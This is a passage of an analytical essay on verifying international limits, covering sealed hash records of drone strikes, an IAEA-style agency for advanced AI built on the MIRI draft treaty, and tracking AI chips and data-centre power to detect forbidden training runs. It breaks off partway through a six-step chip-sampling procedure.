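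The chemical convention has a similar weakness with tear gas. It allows police to use the riot control agent CS on a crowd but bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. States need not accept regular inspections of such agents, so the OPCW cannot verify that they stay with the police. Investigators have had to look for misuse afterwards. Ukraine collected grenade and soil samples near the front, and in each of three cases two laboratories independently confirmed that the samples contained CS.

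Those findings did not show who had used the gas, and the OPCW's experts had no mandate to find out. But CS is not allowed on a battlefield, so its presence there is evidence that somebody broke the rule. A wrecked drone is much weaker evidence, because the permitted version of the drone would be on the battlefield too.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking whether a person had chosen the target in a particular attack, instead of checking what the weapon could do. Their scheme has six steps.

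1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. Her console saves the video and data she saw, a film of her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A computer calculates a short code from this record, called a hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study, stores the hash with the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
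4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes and times into an international archive.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask the state for its record, calculate the hash again and compare it with the one in the archive.

A hash works like a fingerprint for a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file, whether a single word or a two-hour film, into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a state altered one frame of the video after an attack, the new hash would not match the one in the archive.

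To substitute a better-looking record later, a state would need two records with the same hash. The best known general method of finding such a pair for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸. At 10²¹ attempts a second, this would take about 11 billion years.

Nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash, so the inspectors can hold the archive without learning how the army fights. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that even someone who broke into the archive would find no useful intelligence, only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the archive would also record when each console ordered an attack, and an enemy could learn a good deal about a campaign from those times. A leak would do less harm if inspectors collected the data months later.

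### What the records can and cannot prove

Suppose a weapon fires at 14:03:10, but the console's glass box records the command at 14:03:12. If the clocks are right, the command cannot have caused the attack. If instead the command came first, and the weapon's box contains the hash from the console, inspectors know that the weapon was in contact with that console when it fired and that the state has not changed its record since. An honest government could use such evidence to refute a false accusation, which Gubrud and Altmann consider one of its main reasons to take part.

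The hash cannot show that the original record was true. A state could let software send the approval and combine the drone's real video with footage of somebody's hands. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and fake video has become much easier to produce since they wrote. But a state that routinely faked records would need help from the people whose identity codes it used, and any of them might reveal the deception.

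An operator may also approve whatever the machine suggests. If she approves 200 attacks in an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, and all 200 records will be valid. An inquiry could at least learn from them how fast she was working and what information she had. Gubrud and Altmann want to require that a commander be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, which is stricter than anything in the Geneva text.

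The scheme's most serious gap is that it covers only registered weapons. A state could keep several thousand drones without glass boxes, use them in the same battle as its registered ones, and deny that they were its own. If both sides bought the same motors and cameras, investigators might struggle to prove otherwise.

The scheme also suits the armed drones of 2013 better than those of today. The glass box on the weapon is supposed to detect the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun, and inspectors download its data later. That would work on a large aircraft that returns to base. Many of the drones used in Ukraine explode on their targets, which would destroy the box. Inspectors would then have only the evidence from the console, unless the drone had transmitted its own data before exploding.

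If each glass box cost $20, which is a guess, boxes for the roughly two million drones that Ukraine made in 2024 would cost $40 million, which a country at war could probably afford. Access would be harder to arrange, because the consoles are in cellars and vehicles near the front, and few commanders would reveal those locations to foreign inspectors.

Inspectors would not have to open every record, however. In 2014 Gubrud suggested that they might examine a quota of records at random, as well as those from suspicious attacks. Suppose software had chosen the target in 1 per cent of a state's registered attacks and inspectors could recognise such a case when they saw it. The chance that a random sample of 300 records includes at least one is

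1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A sample of 300 records would probably be enough, no matter how many thousands of attacks the state had carried out. But the state would have to show outsiders 300 films of its operators at work, and the sample would miss any attack by an unregistered drone.

Newer cryptography could reduce what the state has to reveal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which each side locks in its secret data with codes that work much like these hashes, then supplies "zero-knowledge proofs", which show that a statement about the data is true without revealing the data. The paper is about warheads, but a state could in principle use the same method to prove that an approval with a registered operator's code preceded every recorded firing, without opening any film. The system also lets Russia use its own national hash standard alongside the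 American one, and the seal holds as long as either standard remains secure. That would help with a practical objection to Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which is that a government may suspect a rival has found a weakness in the rival's own standard.

Similar cryptographic methods might one day prove which software a drone was running, but they are still slow for large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which a proof for one use of a 13-billion-parameter language model took 803 seconds. The image-recognition software in a drone is far smaller, and the proof could wait until after the flight if the drone came back. But none of this cryptography would help if a machine held the operator's code, because the state could then prove that approval had come before every attack even though no person had given it.

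### What outsiders can check

CNAS suggests avoiding the software problem by limiting features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, range and payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that people steer. Several Cold War treaties worked this way, limiting whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

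Gubrud and Altmann also thought that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, since most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. But armies would have to give up remotely piloted drones, which Russia and Ukraine both depend on. A rule that outsiders can easily check may therefore forbid too much for any military power to accept.

| Feature | How outsiders might check it | What it reveals about who chooses the targets |
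|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Declarations, visits to factories and depots | Nothing |
| Size and explosive load | Measuring declared or captured drones | Nothing |
| Test ranges | Satellites, visits, intelligence | Large trials without operators would be suspicious |
| Communication links | Examining wreckage, listening for radio signals | A drone without any link is probably autonomous in its last moments |
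| Exports | Licences, customs records, sales material | Sellers may advertise an autonomous mode |

Limits on the number of drones or their explosive load could still reduce the harm from a swarm, whether a person or software chose its targets. These limits would be easier to enforce for large drones than for small ones. Satellite images can show how many bombers are on an airfield, but thousands of small drones fit into an ordinary warehouse, and a soldier can turn a camera drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade.

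Inspectors may have more success looking for tests. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive development and trials under autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide activity on this scale. This seems right for large swarms, which have to practise together, but is less convincing for a single drone. Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten-drone test near Bakhmut became public only about two years after the test. An army can also test target selection while obeying the treaty, by having operators approve every attack and recording what the software would have done without them. After a few thousand attacks, it would know fairly well how a version of the drone that didn't need approval would perform.

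The best physical clue is whether a weapon has a communication link. Gubrud wrote that if a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator, one may reasonably infer that it is meant to operate autonomously. The drones that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike had no antennas, which is this kind of evidence. Investigators also have to rule out a cable, because some pilots in Ukraine steer their drones through a thin trailing optical fibre. Even a drone with no link may be flying at a target that a person marked before launch.

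Export controls would work best on finished weapons, because a manufacturer that sells an autonomous mode has to tell buyers about it, and they will want to see it work. Parties could also copy the chemical convention's trade rule and refuse to sell armed drones to states outside the treaty. That would pressure outsiders only if the main exporters had joined, and Türkiye, one of them, opposes binding rules.

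### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of banning a weapon without checking compliance. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, as CNAS notes, but the Soviet Union had a veto there throughout its secret biological weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, not through any treaty procedure.

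Biological weapons resemble the two-version drone more closely than chemical weapons do. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and later grow a new one from a tiny sample. Biological weapons inspectors would therefore have faced some of the same problems as drone inspectors, though they might still have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

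Some bans hold without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on bullets that expand in the body, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. But armies lose little by giving these weapons up, and a surgeon could tell from the injuries what had caused them. CNAS points out that fear of reprisal can enforce a ban in wartime only if each side can see what the other is doing. Soldiers attacked by a drone can't tell whether an operator approved the strike, so each side could suspect the other of cheating, rightly or wrongly, and use this as a reason to cheat too.

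An unverified ban on autonomous weapons would have more effect on what armies do in peacetime. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that punish violations and require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report what they know. They also want an independent organisation to watch for breaches, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for those weapons. In a country with a free press, an army would find it hard to order autonomous weapons openly, write manuals for them or train thousands of soldiers to use them. A dictatorship could do all this with less risk of exposure, so democratic governments have a fair reason to hesitate before accepting such a ban.

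An army without manuals and training for the forbidden mode would be poorly prepared to use it. It could still change the software in an afternoon once a war began, but its commanders would then be sending out thousands of drones that their soldiers had never practised with in that mode, and they would have to worry that the drones might attack their own side.

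## Nuclear safeguards as a model for an international AI agency

Inspectors would struggle to find out what a drone's software does, but they could count the chips used to train a large AI model, because training one takes thousands. People who want an international agency for advanced AI therefore often model it on nuclear control, which works mainly by keeping account of uranium and plutonium. Nuclear control is one reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. AI chips resemble uranium and plutonium in that very few companies can make the best ones. But a chip can be misused without going missing from the accounts, and developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability.

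### The plan that failed in 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The plan was based on a report from that March by a group under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group concluded that inspections would not be enough while each country ran its own nuclear plants, because much of the work that leads to a reactor also leads to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess people's motives. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

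Baruch added that countries that broke the rules should face punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

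Both sides had a good reason for the order in which they wanted inspection and disarmament to happen. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its programme while the United States still had its bombs. The United States, under the Soviet timetable, would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. An AI agreement between a leading country and one that is catching up could run into the same dispute.

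### How nuclear control works now

The IAEA began work in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use its help for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force only in 1970, twenty-four years after Baruch's speech, and by then Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, while every other party promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all parties kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from countries that had the technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but nearly every other country is a party.

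The inspectors' task is to notice in time if a country diverts enough material for a bomb. The IAEA calls that amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The figures allow for some losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

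How soon inspectors should notice that material has been diverted depends on how long the country would need to make a weapon from it. The target is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a well-prepared country could turn into a bomb within weeks. It is three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that needs further enrichment.

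The accounts rest on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and sends out 30, so it should contain 110. If inspectors find only 101, nine kilograms are missing, which is more than the eight kilograms that make up a significant quantity. This method works well for reactor fuel in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, but less well in a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could fall within the measurement error. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and sensors.

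Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a country has declared. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but each country decides whether to accept it.

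### Three designs for an AI agency

*Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, said that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It proposed that the agency supervise superintelligence, not prevent it. It said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. It suggested that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law.

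A few weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but noted that only the UN's member states could create one. *International governance of civilian AI* (August 2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an agency that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles with a commentary on each.

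| Proposal | Powers | Membership | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Inspect systems, require audits, test for safety, restrict deployment and set security levels | Left open | An unspecified level of capability, or of resources such as compute |
| Trager and colleagues | Certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI meets international standards | Countries that seek certification | Trade with certified countries in AI chips or in goods made with AI |
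| Scher and colleagues | Register chips, approve and monitor training, and ban the largest training runs and some research | The United States and China at first, then as many others as possible | 10²² operations for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban, and any cluster above 16 top-end chips |

The plan by Trager and colleagues resembles the UN's civil aviation agency more than the IAEA. The aviation agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines but does not inspect the airlines itself. Under the plan, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Governments that wanted trade would therefore have a reason to regulate, and no foreign inspector would need to enter a laboratory. The drawbacks are that the plan leaves out military AI and that a certificate means little if the national regulator is weak.

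A certifier would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and South Korea pair a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger. Most of the others rely on a written description, and a quarter of the legal instruments in the study cover only one sector, such as finance. But almost every jurisdiction addresses the same four functions and borrows from the same few international documents, so an agency could start with those.

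### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. Training the model described in the first section, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would take about six times that limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ operations. A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show all the code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.

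The chip rules make these limits enforceable. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. On optimistic assumptions, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

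The draft would also ban or control research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Scher and colleagues admit that research bans are normally a bad idea, but they think this one is necessary because AI improves through better methods as well as more computing, so limiting computing alone would only slow AI progress.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues say the council copies the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, and none of its 35 members has a veto. The difference matters most for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, because the council would have to approve them. The draft seems to let either country refuse an inspection of its own data centres.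 Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The two countries' spies would have to make up for the weaker inspections, and the draft commits both governments to using them.

A country could leave the agreement after twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During those months, the other members could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate with them. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting them only if, among other conditions, researchers had built up a record over several years of solving the problem of control.

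MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the 2025 draft's thresholds and its proposal to reach the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then open channels between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of this plan. The 2025 draft was published in a proceedings volume in July 2026, and some legislators have taken up its aim. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence at home and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti runs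 ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws.

Governments could create an international agency before agreeing to a treaty this strict. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, points out that governments created the IAEA under one treaty and negotiated the NPT and the START agreements on long-range nuclear weapons as separate ones. The IAEA had been operating for thirteen years when the NPT gave it most of its present job. An AI agency could similarly start by inspecting companies that volunteered.

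The American government opposes even that much. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders in September, and that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. At the Security Council the next day, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said that governments should build their own expertise and limit their cooperation to sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France asked for an international framework and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but neither went as far as asking for inspectors.

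One rival design revives the Baruch Plan's idea that nations should not run the dangerous plants themselves. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project with a monopoly on building human-level AI. Its model is Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s. A monopoly would make cheating easier to define, since any other large project would be a violation. But the United States would have to place its lead under joint ownership, and it would gain less than it gave up unless it feared the race more than it valued winning.

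### Where chips resemble uranium

AI chips have fewer suppliers than uranium, which makes them easier to control in that respect. As MIRI notes, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Many countries mine uranium, and about a dozen can enrich it. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, nuclear exporters formed a group to agree on what they would sell. A similar group for chips would need very few members.

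Taiwan's membership would be awkward because most countries do not recognise it as a state and China claims it. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The bottleneck in chip production may not last. The United States already uses it to hold China back, which gives China a strong reason to build its own chip factories and chipmaking machines.

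Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, though finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Nuclear plants can also be hard to spot. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which Western governments revealed only in 2009.

### Where the comparison fails

Manufacturers produce AI chips by the million, and hospitals, banks, film studios and universities all use them. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology has many users, spreads quickly and fits into many different systems, and because developers keep the most advanced work secret. He called verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible.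 He is probably right about a ban on all dangerous AI on every computer, but his claim is too sweeping for the largest data centres, which are few and use enormous amounts of electricity.

A country that diverts plutonium leaves a gap in its accounts, but someone can use a registered chip for a forbidden training run without moving it, and the chip will still be there at the next inventory. A register can reveal missing chips but not misused ones, so inspectors also need some way to tell what the chips are doing. A forbidden run also produces a file that anyone can copy, whereas the same eight kilograms of plutonium can go into only one bomb at a time.

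Inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation than they do under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. On the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, a registered data centre with 1,600 H100s (around $50 million at 2025 prices) could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, well before the next 90-day update of the register. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until hardware can do some of the checking.

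The limit of 10²⁴ operations also lacks the firm physical basis of a significant quantity, which reflects how much material a bomb needs. MIRI mentions an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many operations by 2025, and none was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and they chose a low number to leave a margin for error and for better methods. A government that does not share their fears could object that the limit would forbid many products people already use safely.

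The margin may not last long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today will need only 10²², the point below which the draft requires no approval at all, after

ln 100 ÷ ln r years

With r = 3, this takes 4.2 years. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that r might be as high as 60 for abilities that some developer has already reached, which would cut the time to about 13 months. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen like this. The AI agency could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

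So the treaty depends heavily on its research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, and they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on them. They cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The law failed to prevent a leak in 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Nuclear control survived such leaks because people who knew how to build a bomb still couldn't get the plutonium. If the chips needed for dangerous AI became common enough, people would need only a leaked method to build it.

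Separating peaceful technology from dangerous technology is also harder with AI than with nuclear power. Power reactors usually run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, but an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. No instrument measures how close a general AI model is to superintelligence. Under the NPT, a country can give up nuclear weapons and still use nuclear power, but the ability that makes a general AI model useful to a chemist or programmer may also make it dangerous. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow today's general models and narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, but it would forbid the improved general models that companies most want to sell.

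Nuclear control began after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, when nobody doubted what the weapon could do. The evidence about superintelligence consists of forecasts and of accidents with much weaker systems. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that a 10 per cent risk of extinction is reason enough to stop, since governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. The argument is sound if the 10 per cent is right, but that figure is an opinion about an unprecedented event, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate how often components such as pumps fail.

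The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a shared belief in the danger would not be enough to produce an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what the bomb did and still failed to agree. They cooperated on the NPT two decades later, when each had thousands of warheads and both wanted to stop other countries from getting any. The MIRI draft would require more than the NPT did, because the two leading countries would have to stop as well. It may have one advantage, which is that a country that secretly built an AI nobody could control would be among the victims, whereas a country that cheats on the NPT gets a weapon it can use. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would have less reason to cheat than Stalin had if they believed this, but more reason if they believed they could control what they built.

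### A privileged few

India has long objected that the NPT divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, an arrangement a senior Indian politician called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed, and two of them, the United States and Russia, still own nearly 90 per cent of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Partly out of frustration with the lack of disarmament, 122 states voted in 2017 for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

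An AI agency could repeat the pattern. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China make the rules, appoint the head of the technical body and decide who else may join the council, while other parties may attend some discussions by invitation. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a medium-sized training run in Brazil or India, but Brazil and India would have no say over one in California. Certification has a milder version of this problem, because countries with large markets could set the standards by making market access depend on meeting them. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that fail basic safety requirements, but exclusion from the European Union would be a much stronger threat than exclusion from a small country.

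The draft is fairer than the NPT in one important way. Its ban on large training runs would apply to the United States and China too, whereas the NPT lets some states keep nuclear weapons that the others must forgo. The two countries would still keep some advantages, including most of the world's AI chips and the models they had already trained. If American models were stronger when training stopped, China would remain behind and might object much as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The United States might object as well, since Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

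Other countries matter because they could eventually do the forbidden work themselves. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use sanctions where persuasion failed. The precedent is the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop research and water supplies, which governments value.

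Sharing AI would be easier than sharing reactors, because a poor country can use a model in a foreign data centre over the internet without waiting ten years for a power station. But the supplier can switch off access, which would leave the recipient dependent on the countries whose privileges it resented. It would be less dependent if several countries supplied the service, or if members could hold their own registered chips under inspection, as NPT members do with their reactors.

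Nuclear history suggests that such benefits win over some countries and not others. Help with medicine and electricity was a good reason to join the NPT for a country with no prospect of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the weapon, and no offer of civilian technology persuaded them to give it up. Countries far from building advanced AI would probably join an agreement in return for good access to existing models, though less eagerly if they could already download capable ones for free. A country that believed superintelligence would make it rich or safe would want far more in return for agreeing not to build it.

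## Checking limits on AI training by tracking chips and power

A register of AI chips cannot show whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out, and much later work builds on it. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022.) Governments would track every AI chip from the factory onwards, the chips would occasionally record what they are working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips. No government operates such a system yet. Some of its parts exist, but others are only designs.

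### How big a forbidden run is

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips that such a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, the chip Shavit used for his estimates, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might achieve 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a training run of 10²⁶ operations over that period needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

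A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training, needs only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts over the same period. The chips would fit into about three shipping containers. McGinnis's claim that AI research can go on in a garage is therefore nearly right for a run of this size, though it is wrong for the larger run.

Current Nvidia chips are two to three times as fast as the H100. The larger run needs 9,600 chips if each performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed Shavit assumed for future hardware. Power use falls by less than the number of chips, because faster chips use more electricity. If each one uses twice as much as an H100, the site draws 27 megawatts. Spreading the run over a year instead of 100 days also reduces the equipment needed, to 7,900 H100s drawing 11 megawatts.

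### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors would start at the few factories that can make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023 and thought inspectors could watch their key machines by video, much as they watch nuclear fuel plants. Each chip would get a permanent serial number. Whoever held the chips at each later stage, such as cutting, packaging or transport, would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its buyer, an international directory would link its number to the owner, who would have to report its sale or destruction.

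Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect tracking to work for new chips because so few companies are involved in making them. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If a factory refused to let inspectors track its output, the parties could stop production there as a last resort. A secret factory for the best chips is not feasible today, but it would become easier to build if older and simpler chips were enough for dangerous AI.

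Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Using public sources, it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with unidentified owners, and 3.4 million belong to small companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. That is more than thirty times the number needed for the training run of 10²⁶ operations. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is only an upper limit on what one cheat could have gathered.

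Governments could require declarations from chip owners now, without any new technology. But even a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would miss about 20,000 chips. That is slightly too few to finish the larger run in 100 days, but far more than the smaller run needs.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups verification methods by the access they require. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but inspectors can enter a building only if the government agrees. A search for undeclared sites would therefore begin from outside the country, with methods such as satellite imagery.

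Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits into a single container with ordinary air conditioning.

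The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether satellite images can reveal data centres, using a program that looks for them. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 megawatts, but they could hardly visit all those above 0.1.

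Purchases may also reveal a hidden site. A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and suppliers keep records of their customers. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the American research organisation RAND and his colleagues suggest checking these records and the accounts of companies that might be hiding something. A government could forge the documents, but that would involve more people who might talk.

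The site in the example, with its 29,000 chips, would therefore be fairly easy to find if nobody tried to hide it, but a state that meant to cheat would try. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner took trouble to conceal them, though they think that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The register reduces the danger over time, because a hidden site could not get new chips if inspectors tracked all of them from the factory, so the search for hidden sites matters most when an agreement starts.

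### Finding out what declared chips have done

For declared sites, Shavit proposed a procedure with six steps.

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the AI model that the chip holds in its memory, and calculates a hash of the copy, the same kind of code that would protect the records of drone attacks.
2. The chip stores the hash, and its owner keeps the copy.
3. The developer also keeps a history of each training run, with the data in the order of use, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
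4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The developer must produce a training history that leads to the copy behind each hash.
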